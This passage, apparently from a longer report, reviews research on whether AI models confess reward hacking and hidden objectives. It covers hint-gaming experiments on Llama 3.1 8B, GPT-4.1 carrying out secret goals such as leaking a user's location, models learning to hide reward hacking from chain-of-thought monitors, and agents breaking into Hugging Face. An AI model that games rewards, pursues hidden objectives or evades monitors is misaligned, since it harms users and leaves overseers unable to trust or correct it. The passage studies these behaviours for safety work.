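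Confessions can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. In preliminary comparisons, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought. Those comparisons mostly tested whether a hint had influenced an answer, which confessions were not designed to reveal. However, OpenAI's confession approach still works when a model writes no chain of thought.

### Admitting a shortcut while using it

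Trial-and-error training increases models' use of shortcuts faster than it increases their disclosure of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, discusses reasoning models that came to rely more on hints in their instructions without a matching rise in disclosure.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to teach disclosure before this happens. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A.

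The researchers first trained the model to imitate examples, covering two kinds of hint, in which the reasoning admits that a hint changed the answer. They then trained it by trial and error with a flawed reward that favored following hints, including five kinds absent from the first stage. For comparison, they used the same reward to train a model that had skipped the first stage and one first trained to ignore hints.

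| Training before the flawed reward | Hidden use of hints before the flawed reward | Hidden use of hints afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 88% |
| Ignoring hints | 2.5% | 99% |
| Admitting hints | 6% | 6% |

These figures give the share of all answers that followed one of the five new kinds of hint without admitting it. All three models eventually followed the hints at least 99% of the time. Training a model to admit hints therefore did not stop it from gaming the reward, but it did lead the model to admit nearly all of the gaming. A developer who compared the models before they were trained on the flawed reward would have preferred the one trained to ignore hints, which later admitted almost none of its gaming.

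By the end of training, the model mentioned hints almost every time. This was nearly always accurate because hints had changed almost every answer, so it couldn't show whether the model had learned to recognise their influence. Turpin and colleagues therefore examined earlier points in training, when the model still ignored some hints. They averaged the share of hint-driven answers where the model admitted the hint's influence and the share of unaffected answers where it reported none. Chance would give 50%. The model reached 77% at its best, then fell to 57% near the end of training.

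The model's admissions also became less useful. Early in training, it named both the hinted answer and the one it would otherwise have chosen in many of them. Later, it often mentioned only that there was a hint. A developer trying to repair the reward would still learn that something was wrong, but would learn less about how the hint affected the answer.

The model lost no reward by admitting that it had used a hint, because the reward depended only on the final answer. Turpin and colleagues warn developers against penalising models for what they admit in their reasoning. They cite earlier work in which heavy training against a chain-of-thought monitor taught models to hide their reward hacking rather than stop it. They suggest using the admissions to find and fix flaws in the reward before retraining the model.

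### Confessing under instructions to stay silent

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether a model would admit things against its instructions. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a false answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the examples involved a secret goal.

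The researchers then gave the model longer jobs, each with an objective it was told to keep secret. In one, it had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it had to book flights only on American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers questioned the model about its objectives.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, while the trained version nearly always admitted it did. Li and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. The score rose from 0 to 0.98. For example, a model would score 0.98 if it admitted 97 of 100 hidden objectives and made one false admission in 100 ordinary runs. When questioned further, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending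 on the task.

False admissions occurred in at most 1% of ordinary runs, but even at this rate, most admissions could be false if hidden objectives were much rarer in use than in the tests. Half of the test runs had a hidden objective. If only one run in 1,000 had one, 100,000 runs would produce about 97 true admissions and up to 1,000 false ones, so as few as about one admission in eleven would be true.

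In further experiments, the researchers trained the model only to admit false answers already written into the conversation, not to produce them itself, and much of the effect disappeared. On difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong, training it to label its answers as false hardly helped, because it believed they were right. Training it to report its own mistaken beliefs worked much better. Rewarding a model for correct statements may therefore not make it more honest if it doesn't believe them.

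This training may also have made the model less likely to obey the instruction to stay silent. On a separate test, the model followed developer instructions that conflicted with the user's 61% of the time, down from 72% before the training. Li and colleagues think this drop contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause.

The hidden objectives were also written in the model's instructions. The model only had to reveal what it had read, whereas a model that reports a flawed scorer must first work out what the scorer fails to check. Li and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to goals that a model acquires in training, particularly ones it cannot describe. In other experiments, small models could recognise reward hacking and still misdescribed their own.

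### An admission comes after the harm

A separate reward for confessions can give a model a higher score for using a gap and admitting it afterwards than for reporting it first. In the customer table example, a model that invents the three records earns 1 point under the original scorer and another for an honest confession, for a total of 2. A model that marks the records as unreadable from the start earns nothing for the table and 1 point for its honest account.

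OpenAI acknowledges that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it". Li and colleagues likewise found that their trained model completed its hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as before training. Confession training could in principle make models more willing to warn people in advance, but neither result suggests that it does.

During training, the delay may not matter much. Developers run the same kind of task many times, so they can use an admission about one attempt as a warning about the next. If they fix the scorer for the customer table, training no longer rewards the model for inventing records.

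Outside training, an admission can come too late. A confession after the attack on Hugging Face would have helped investigators, but the agents would already have taken private data. OpenAI found that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Such monitors can give warning even if an agent doesn't decide to report, provided it writes down enough of its reasoning.

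The exit option in ImpossibleBench is better evidence that models can report before they cheat, because models flagged the problem instead of cheating. This worked when the model had a clear instruction to report and a way to exit the task immediately. The agents that refused to join the Hugging Face attack had neither.

### Stronger skills for either use

Training a model to look for flaws and describe them might also make it better at exploiting them. Turpin and colleagues raise this concern about their own method. In their experiments, the shortcuts were so simple that every model learned them, so the training could not make gaming much more common. On harder tasks, where a model has to reason its way to a shortcut, practice at discussing shortcuts might help it find ones it would otherwise miss.

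This concern is plausible because Beigi and colleagues found that a model can still know its scorer's flaws after it stops exploiting them. A later change in incentives could lead the model to exploit them again.

Other evidence suggests that the risk is manageable. Inoculation prompting greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour that followed reward hacking, even though the models practised the same hacks. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes and found no significant change in its ability to complete hidden objectives. Its scores on three difficult tests of knowledge and mathematics also held up once they told it to reason step by step. This is some evidence that a model can become more willing to disclose without becoming more capable of harm. But they did not train it to find flaws, so their results provide little evidence about methods that train a model to do both.

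For software, supporters of AI flaw-finding can reply that a flaw stops being useful to attackers once people install the fix. This benefit depends on how quickly that happens. In early November 2026, more than 4,400 of the flaws Anthropic had reported had no known fix, and the security firms had not yet reviewed most of what its models had found. In May, Anthropic had judged that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It gave its partners early access so they could repair important software before models with similar skills became widely available.
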